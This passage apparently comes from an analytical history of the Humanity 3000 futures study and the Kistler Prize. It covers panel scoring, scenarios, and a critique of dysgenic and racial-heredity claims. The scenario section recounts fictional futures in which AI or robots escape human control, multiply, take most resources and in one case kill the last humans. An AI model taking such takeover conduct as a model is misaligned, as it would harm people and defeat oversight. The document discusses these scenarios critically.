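| Human–environment dynamics | 4.114 | 4.163 | 4.095 | 70.13 | 1 |
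| Human genetics | 4.302 | 3.951 | 4.098 | 69.66 | 2 |
| Nanotechnology | 4.311 | 3.814 | 3.930 | 64.62 | 4 |
| Governance | 3.091 | 4.429 | 4.000 | 54.76 | 5 |
| Increasing intelligence | 3.667 | 4.024 | 3.548 | 52.35 | 6 |
| Control of forces that could destroy humanity | 2.891 | 4.341 | 3.788 | 47.54 | 8 |
| Conscious technology | 3.545 | 3.548 | 3.738 | 47.02 | 9 |

(The project's own table has "Forms of Movement" in place of governance, apparently by mistake, since the factor with that number in the questionnaire is about forms of government.)

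"Increasing intelligence" meant growth in individual and collective intelligence that helps people deal with unexpected problems. It ranked sixth, with an index of 52.35 (3.667 × 4.024 × 3.548). Control over the forces that could destroy humanity ranked eighth, with an index of 47.54 (2.891 × 4.341 × 3.788). Panellists considered control more important than increasing intelligence and easier for policy to affect, and only governance had a higher importance score. Control ranked lower than intelligence only because the panel found it less plausible. It would have come fifth, with an index of 60.3, if it had had the same plausibility score as intelligence, and first if it had had nanotechnology's.

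That low score was for control over destructive forces, so panellists who expected humanity to lose control of nuclear weapons or engineered viruses had reason to mark it down, and their pessimism lowered its rank. The score therefore does not show confidence that catastrophe will be avoided. A study meant to identify what deserves more attention should not rank a problem lower because people expect it to go badly. A poor chance of success can justify working on something else only if more effort would not improve the odds, and the policy score already measured whether it would.

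The average answer was 2.891, but panellists' written comments suggest that they did not all interpret the question the same way. One asked which forces the questionnaire meant. Another was sure that destruction "just won't happen" in the next thousand years, while a third expected technology to advance faster than people's ability to control it. One wanted to know whether humanity would count as destroyed if most people chose to replace themselves with a superior, non-human form.

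The index would have been a poor guide even if the panel had scored the catastrophes themselves. Suppose one event has a 1 percent chance of killing ten billion people, and another is certain to kill ten million. Expected deaths are 100 million for the unlikely event and ten million for the certain one. On the panel's scales, the unlikely event might score 1 for plausibility and 5 for importance, and the certain one 5 and 3. If policy could affect both equally, the certain event's index would be three times as high, even though its expected death toll is only a tenth as large.

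This happens because the importance scale stops at 5. Human extinction can count for at most five times as much as something trivial, even though it would also prevent every later generation from existing. The plausibility scale can't go below 1, so a nearly impossible event still gets a fifth of the weight of a certain one. Using estimated probabilities and an importance scale with no upper limit would fix both problems, though many of the probabilities over a thousand years would be guesses.

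Artificial intelligence was not one of the 19 factors. It appeared only in the definition of conscious technology, as a field that might combine with others, such as nanotechnology and genetic engineering, to produce technologically augmented humans. Panellists therefore could not score machines that remain separate from people. One raised the subject under the question about extraterrestrial contact, writing that contact with "a truly alien intelligence right here on Earth" was more important and more immediate. Another warned, much as Judge did, that intelligence implies neither wisdom nor morality, and recalled how many of Hitler's SS had doctorates.

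### Three ways to lose control of machines

Jerome Glenn and Theodore Gordon, the project's directors, incorporated the panel's comments into the six scenarios. Machines had a much larger role in the scenarios than in the list of factors. Glenn was the main author of two of the three scenarios in which people lose control, and Gordon was the main author of the third.

In Glenn's "End of Humanity and the Rise of Phoenix", terrorism, small nuclear wars and biological and nanotechnological poisons wreck much of the world in the twenty-first century. Survivors create artificial life forms to run their energy, food, water and telecommunications, and these life forms have restored some order by the twenty-third century. By then, many people have given up on thinking and retreated into drugs and cybersex. Humanity dies out by the twenty-fourth century, partly because of new diseases. The artificial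 life forms may also have come to see people as dangerous and killed the last of them.

"The Great Divides", also by Glenn, has no such disaster. Humanity splits into people who reject much advanced technology and people who merge with it. The merged group designs an artificial life form to find and destroy weapons left behind by terrorists. Its success speeds up research, and the resulting artificial life becomes too varied for any human to understand or control. Some of it may even keep the peace between the two groups.

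Gordon's "The Rise and Fall of the Robot Empire" describes in the most detail how humans lose control. Robots begin with dull and dangerous jobs. By 2200 there are about 100 million of them, which can repair and copy themselves and are evolving. In 2235 their users connect most of them to shared networks, because sharing what each robot learns is a cheap way to make them all cleverer. As resources become scarce, more and more go to the robots, which use them more efficiently than humans do. From about 2500, human "cyber commandos" study the machines' weaknesses and, over three generations, remove their ability to replicate. Humans regain control, though by 3000 most of them are part machine.

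In each story, the trouble starts with a useful machine. People lose control because they come to depend on the machines for survival, stop understanding them, or let them multiply and compete. Gordon's version is the most instructive because it does not require hostile robots. Each owner has a good reason to connect a robot to the network, and robots end up with most of the world's resources without anyone deciding that they should.

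All three stories are weakest on the machines' goals. Glenn's artificial life kills people in one scenario and keeps the peace in another, but he describes no difference in its design that would explain this. Panellists noticed the gap when commenting on the drafts in the second round, in early 2000. One asked where the robots' goals would come from. Another argued that evolution needs selection as well as variation, and that people would have no reason to give up control over which designs were copied. That is a fair objection to Gordon's robots, but his own story suggests that owners might give up that control gradually in return for robots that did their jobs better.

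The panel was even less convinced by the robots' defeat. One member doubted that machines cleverer than humans would fall for the commandos' plan, and another compared the story to science fiction that works only if the characters ignore every clue. Several expected humans and machines to merge instead. A more general objection was that anyone who can foresee an abuse of technology will probably prevent it, so overreaction is the greater danger. This assumes that the people who foresee an abuse can stop it, but in Gordon's story the users who benefit from the network make the decision.

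One respondent cited a Stanford seminar that discussed books by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec and asked whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. The same respondent sent in passages from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the mail bomber known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski's argument is more careful than the scenarios, and his crimes do not affect it. He thought people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines made better ones. Society would eventually depend on the machines so completely that switching them off would amount to suicide, even though they had never needed to seize power.

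Kurzweil commented on the scenarios when they appeared on his website in March 2002. He praised their treatment of nonbiological intelligence, but wrote that the changes Gordon and Glenn described would "arrive much earlier in my view". He based this on his "law of accelerating returns", the idea that technological progress keeps speeding up. He was right about language. By about 2200, Gordon's robots can understand natural language and reason through situations their designers did not expect, but AI systems could do both by 2026. Robots that build copies of themselves in large numbers still do not exist.

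Some panellists had also found the dates too late. One called 2235 "far too late" for networking robots. Others made predictions that were too early, including one who thought brain implants that raise intelligence might be available by 2010.

A contributor to The Millennium Project's collection of comments on the study went further, expecting machines to reach human intelligence within a few decades and then quickly surpass it by several orders of magnitude. The contributor compared humans trying to see much further ahead to blue-green algae trying to predict the future of apes. If that is right, the scenarios' accounts of the year 3000 are worth little as forecasts. Their accounts of why people hand over control are more useful, because those decisions would come early, while humans were still making them.

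## The Kistler Prize, the book award and the dispute over heredity

The Kistler Prize, the foundation's award for work on the connection between human heredity and human society, had twelve winners between 2000 and 2011. They included Svante Pääbo, who sequenced Neanderthal DNA, and Arthur Jensen, who attributed differences in average intelligence between races mainly to inheritance. Kistler feared that modern birth patterns were damaging the gene pool. Critics and defenders of the foundation have argued over how much this fear influenced its work.

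### The prize and its winners

A 2008 blog post by Nelson Lima, *Welcome to the future!*, preserves what appears to be the foundation's own statement of the prize's purpose. In it, the foundation argued that technology and political ideologies had affected reproduction and were changing "the rules of Darwinian selection", while leaders ignored the problem. It wanted to reward scientists who demonstrated how "current genetic trends in human populations" affect the long-term survival of humanity and its culture. The statement also called for "unbiased research", but a prize for demonstrating a connection excludes good studies that look for one and find none.

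The foundation's press announcements described the prize more mildly, as honouring original work on the relationship between the human genome and society, so a scientist whose work did not concern birth rates could win it. Most winners fit this description better than the other one.

| Year | Winner | Known for |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Edward O. Wilson | Sociobiology, the study of how social behaviour evolves |
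| 2001 | Richard Dawkins | The gene-centred view of evolution and the idea of the meme |
| 2002 | Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza | Tracing ancient migrations through genes |
| 2003 | Arthur Jensen | Research on general intelligence, and claims about race and IQ |
| 2004 | Vincent Sarich | Dating the split between humans and African apes |
| 2005 | Thomas Bouchard | Studying twins who grew up apart |
| 2006 | Doreen Kimura | Research on sex differences in the brain and cognition |
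| 2007 | Spencer Wells | The Genographic Project, which maps human migration with DNA |
| 2008 | Craig Venter | Sequencing the human genome, including his own |
| 2009 | Svante Pääbo | Recovering and reading ancient DNA |
| 2010 | Leroy Hood | Inventing machines that read and make DNA and proteins |
| 2011 | Charles Murray | *The Bell Curve*, on IQ and social class in America |

Each winner received $100,000 and a gold medallion set in a leaded glass sculpture. Most accounts give the medallion's weight as 180 grams, but the announcement of Kimura's award gives it as 200. The foundation had an endowment of $25 million, according to a Seattle Times report that the biologist Jonathan Eisen quoted in *Human evolution prize* (2007).

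Dawkins received his prize at a Humanity 3000 meeting in August 2001. Michael Shermer, who was there, wrote in Skeptic that the citation praised Dawkins for treating genes and memes (ideas or habits that spread as people copy them from one another) as two kinds of replicator. Wilson helped to present the award, and the other guests included Jensen and Bouchard, who both won the prize within four years. Hood had spoken at a seminar in 1999, so the foundation chose at least three of its winners from people it already knew.

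Sarich's career shows how hard it is to sort the winners into respectable and disreputable ones. In the 1960s he and Allan Wilson compared blood proteins from different species by measuring the strength of immune reactions to them. They showed that these proteins had changed at a fairly steady rate, and used the differences as a clock to date when species had separated. They estimated that humans had separated from the African apes only four to six million years ago, which was a revolutionary suggestion at the time, according to Schoenemann (2018), in *Sarich, Vincent*. But in the year he won the prize, Sarich also published *Race: The Reality of Human Differences* with Frank Miele, who had worked with Kistler on *Reflections on Life* the year before.

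The four winners from 2007 to 2010 all worked on genomes. Hood's 1986 automated DNA sequencer was the key technology behind the Human Genome Project, according to Nanowerk's *Foundation For the Future to award $100,000 Kistler Prize* (2010). Pääbo won a Nobel Prize in 2022, according to the Dan David Prize's *Svante Pääbo*.

The foundation also looked for courage in its prizewinners. In the announcement of Kimura's award, Sesh Velamoor said the prize was unique in honouring dedication to research despite "criticism and opposition". SAFS, a Canadian academic-freedom society of which Kimura was the founding president, reprinted the announcement in *Doreen Kimura Wins Kistler Prize* (2007). Kistler said much the same about Venter in the Bellevue Reporter's *Bellevue-based foundation awards $100,000 prize for genome research* (2008).

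Rewarding courage in science is risky because colleagues attack some researchers for being wrong and others for being right too early, and the amount of opposition doesn't show which is which. A panel that rewards courage will tend to favour disputed claims over undisputed work of equal quality.

### The book award

The Walter P. Kistler Book Award, which began in 2003, was worth $10,000. It went to authors of science books that increased public understanding of subjects likely to shape the future of the species. Secondary sources list eight winners, with none for 2010:

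- 2003: Gregory Stock, *Redesigning Humans*
- 2004: Spencer Wells, *The Journey of Man*
- 2005: Steven Pinker, *The Blank Slate*
- 2006: William Calvin, *A Brain for All Seasons*
- 2007: Eric Chaisson, *Epic of Evolution*
- 2008: Chris Stringer, *Homo britannicus*
- 2009: David Archer, *The Long Thaw*
- 2011: Laurence Smith, *The World in 2050*

The first three books are about genes and human nature, but the later ones are mostly about climate, cosmic history and geography. Calvin and Chaisson were both on the foundation's board of advisers in 2006, which again suggests a small circle. The foundation also gave a Science Documentary Film Award and a Science Teacher Award, and in autumn 2009 it added a series of free public lectures.

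### Kistler's argument about dysgenics

Kistler believed that Americans with "negative social behaviors and lower intelligence" were having more children than college graduates. According to the Southern Poverty Law Center, he wrote that the genes behind success were disappearing from the American population as a result, and he warned of the "decay of our civilization and culture". His argument needs four premises:

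1. The traits are heritable.
2. People with less of the valued traits have more children.
3. The resulting genetic change is large enough to matter.
4. Civilisation declines as a result.

The evidence for the first premise is good. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a particular population that is associated with genetic differences. A 1990 report from Bouchard's Minnesota twin study estimated the heritability of IQ at roughly 70 percent, according to the International Society for Intelligence Research (ISIR). Bouchard also found genetic influence on personality, religiosity and political views, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Bouchard Receives Dunnette Prize for Study of Individual Difference*. "Negative social behaviors" is a much vaguer category than IQ, and what counts as one depends partly on who is judging.

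The second premise was true of the United States for much of the twentieth century. In *New evidence of dysgenic fertility for intelligence* (2004), Richard Lynn and Marian Van Court used data from the General Social Survey, a large American opinion survey, to compare people's scores on a ten-word vocabulary test, taken as a measure of intelligence, with how many children they had. They estimated that the genetic component of American intelligence was falling by about 0.9 IQ points a generation. A ten-word test is crude for one person, but vocabulary correlates well with full IQ scores, so the test is more useful for averages over thousands of people.

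The pattern is not permanent, however. The Institute for Family Studies' *Are we headed towards idiocracy* reports that in the twenty-first century, people with higher incomes are beginning to have more children than poorer people, as they did before modern times. Income is only a rough proxy for the traits that worried Kistler, but the change shows that birth patterns can shift quickly.

Breeders of plants and animals use a simple equation to work out how far selection changes a trait, and it applies to the third premise:

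response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the gap between the average of the parents, counting each parent once per child, and the average of the whole population. The response is the expected genetic change in the next generation.

An invented example shows the size of the numbers. Suppose the average IQ is 100, the upper half of the population averages 112 and the lower half 88. People in the upper half have 1.8 children each and people in the lower half 2.2. The average weighted by children is (1.8 × 112 + 2.2 × 88) ÷ 4 = 98.8, so the selection differential is −1.2 points. If heritability is 0.5, the response is −0.6 points per generation. (The Minnesota figure of 0.7 would be too high here, because identical twins share effects of gene combinations that parents don't reliably pass on.)

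A loss of 0.6 points per generation is too small for anyone to notice, but over the forty generations that Citron counted in a thousand years, it would add up to 24 points, which would be a disaster. This is the strongest argument for Kistler's concern, and it explains why the subject appealed to a foundation with such a long horizon. But it depends on the same birth pattern lasting a thousand years and on nobody intervening. The actual pattern may be reversing after little more than a century. Hood also expected people to begin enhancing their genes within a generation, and if he was even roughly right about the direction, deliberate changes could far outweigh a drift of half a point.

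Geneticists can now look for the drift directly. They add up thousands of small genetic differences associated with staying longer in education to produce a "polygenic score", then check whether people with high scores have fewer children. In 2017, Augustine Kong and colleagues found that they do in Iceland, and that the average score had fallen slowly among people born between 1910 and 1990. Kong's team estimated that the decline was equivalent to about 0.04 IQ points a decade, or perhaps 0.3 if the genetic influences that the score misses were changing in the same way. Jonathan Beauchamp reached a similar conclusion about older Americans in 2016. He estimated that the genetic effect reduced schooling by about six weeks per generation, while actual schooling rose by far more.

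So Kistler was right that selection of this kind was happening, but it was slow. Measured IQ rose by around three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, at least ten times as fast as the Icelandic estimate of genetic decline. Better health, smaller families and more schooling probably account for much of the rise. The rise shows that the environment had a much larger effect than selection over the period that alarmed Kistler, but it doesn't rule out a small genetic loss, which a better environment can hide.

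Scores have since started to fall in some rich countries, but evidence from Norway suggests that this is not the decline he predicted. Nearly all young Norwegian men used to take the same test for military service. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found in 2018 that both the rise and the later fall in scores appeared between brothers in the same families. Brothers have the same parents, so a change in which parents have the most children cannot explain why younger brothers score lower than older ones, and the cause must be something in their environment.

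Kistler's fourth premise has the least evidence behind it. A small fall in average IQ does have a larger effect at the extremes. In the invented example, a fall of 0.6 points in one generation would cut the share of people with IQs above 145 by about an eighth, and a society might depend heavily on such people. But how many of them contribute anything also depends on schools, laws and whether they grow up poor. At the 2001 meeting Dawkins warned that "nothing but confusion arises from confounding genetic evolution with cultural evolution". Civilisations can rise or collapse within a few generations, far too quickly for changes in average IQ of this size to be the main cause.

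### Why the argument does not extend to race

The dysgenic argument is about change over time within one population. It would be just as strong or weak in a country with only one ethnic group, and evidence for it is not evidence that racial groups differ genetically in intelligence.

Jensen had connected heredity and race in a famous 1969 article. According to the encyclopedia entry *Jensen, Arthur Robert*, he argued that differences in general intelligence between individuals are mostly genetic, and that the large differences between races and social classes are primarily inherited too. The claim about groups does not follow from the claim about individuals, as the biologist Richard Lewontin explained with an example about seeds. A gardener takes mixed seed from one bag and plants half in rich soil and half in poor soil. The differences in height within each plot are entirely genetic because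 the soil there is uniform, but the difference in average height between the plots comes entirely from the soil.

Black and white Americans have lived in very different conditions, so heritability within either group cannot show what causes a gap between them. Polygenic scores cannot show this either, because most were developed using people of European descent and predict much less well in other populations. The scores also reflect some effects of family background and social position, as well as genes. Cavalli-Sforza, who won the prize the year before Jensen, thought that classifying humans into races was futile.

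Participants in Humanity 3000 often conflated these issues. Inayatullah recalled that a majority, including the psychologist Glayde Whitney, the writer Michael Hart and Jensen, saw overpopulation and illegal immigration to rich countries as among the biggest obstacles facing humanity. Many participants believed that poor countries were having too many children while "the intelligent and the wealthy first world" had too few, and that this would eventually damage the human genome. They were treating a country's wealth as a sign of its people's genes, when differences in wealth could come from environment.

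Others worried about population for environmental reasons, and blamed consumption in rich countries as well as births in poor ones. Ziauddin Sardar and his allies thought high birth rates were a symptom of inequality. Their example was the Indian state of Kerala, whose low population growth they attributed partly to social security and to women's control over their own lives. Where people lack both, children may be the only resource they have. Some on this side considered the genetic argument evil, and the meetings never resolved the dispute. Kerala is strong evidence against the idea that high birth rates are fixed by a people's nature, though it doesn't address differences in fertility within a population.

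### The Pioneer Fund and the 2008 report

In 2008 the Southern Poverty Law Center reported that Kistler had given $200,000 to the Pioneer Fund since 2003 and had become its only donor. Before his gifts, the fund had been slowly running down its money. Its original purpose was "race betterment", by which its founders meant encouraging births among descendants of the white colonists. The Center lists the fund as a hate group. The fund's president since 2002 was J. Philippe Rushton, a Canadian psychologist known for ranking races by brain size and behaviour.

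Those gifts were Kistler's own, and the Center accepted that race science played no part in most of the foundation's work, but it found three links. In 2001 the foundation had given Lynn his $15,000 for a study called "Is Fertility for Intelligence in the United States Dysgenic?" The study may have become his 2004 paper with Van Court, which covers the same question, but no document confirms this. In 2003 the foundation gave Jensen the Kistler Prize, and he later joined the panel that advised on the award. It had also invited several race researchers to its events, including Hart, who called himself a white separatist; the philosopher Michael Levin, who believed that white people were genetically superior to black people; and Whitney, who had written an admiring introduction to the autobiography of David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader.

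Kistler told the Center that he gave to the Pioneer Fund to support "scientific research in the field of human differences", and that he would happily give more. He dismissed criticism of the fund as a matter of its "history and past". He said he had never personally discriminated against anybody or acted on any conclusions of the research, and described his closest colleagues as "a Jew, an East Indian, and a woman".

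Kistler's account of his own conduct may well be true, since a person can fund research into human differences without treating anyone badly. His defence of the fund is weaker, because a donor who cared only about good science had better places to send $200,000. Between 2002 and 2006 the fund gave more than $580,000 to support the work of Lynn, one of its board members, and Rushton, its president. It also supported *American Renaissance*, whose editor argued that black people left to themselves could not sustain civilisation. According to the Center, the fund had no peer review and did not require recipients to show that they had done the work.

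Kistler also defended Jensen, calling him one of the most respected scientists in the study of human intelligence and saying he "doesn't have a racist bone in his body". The Center replied that most experts in the field disagreed about his standing. Some people who rejected Jensen's conclusions still admired him. James Flynn, after whom the rise in test scores is named, spent decades disputing Jensen's views on race. After Jensen died in 2012, Flynn wrote of the "void" he had left, according to ISIR.

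Citron tried to defend the foundation without defending the gifts. He called the foundation "anti-racist" and pointed to the independence of its trustees. He said Jensen had won the prize partly for his courage in standing up to colleagues and partly for devising the "g factor", the general ability that seems to underlie performance on many mental tests. The psychologist Charles Spearman had proposed the g factor in 1904, though Jensen did a great deal of research on it. Citron also said that Kistler had included Whitney in some of the foundation's programmes, but Kistler said he had not invited Whitney.

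Citron, the foundation's executive director, called his benefactor Kistler a "wonderful man" and did not think he was a racist. But he said Kistler had a "distorted view of race" and should "know better than to try to support hate groups", and added, "It's truly tragic."

The foundation's claim to be neutral is most credible for its meetings, where Sardar could argue with Jensen on equal terms, and much less credible for its grant to Lynn. Lynn had already argued in his 1996 book *Dysgenics* that modern populations were deteriorating genetically, so the foundation could guess what answer he would give. A neutral funder might still have paid him, but it would have had good reason to pay a sceptic to examine the same data, and there is no sign that the foundation did so.

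The prize's stated purpose assumed that genetic trends had important long-term effects on society, and Velamoor took a side when he praised Kimura for persisting in a society that prefers to "deny the actuality of difference". Yet Kistler's fears about birth rates do not explain the awards to Pääbo or Cavalli-Sforza, whose work did not support those fears. Murray, who won in 2011, came closest to them in his work. *The Bell Curve*, which he wrote with Richard Herrnstein, has a chapter arguing that American birth patterns were putting downward pressure on intelligence. The foundation chose him three years after the Center's report, so the criticism had evidently not deterred the foundation from the subject. No account of the advisory panel's discussions has surfaced to show whether Kistler pressed for Murray or any other winner.
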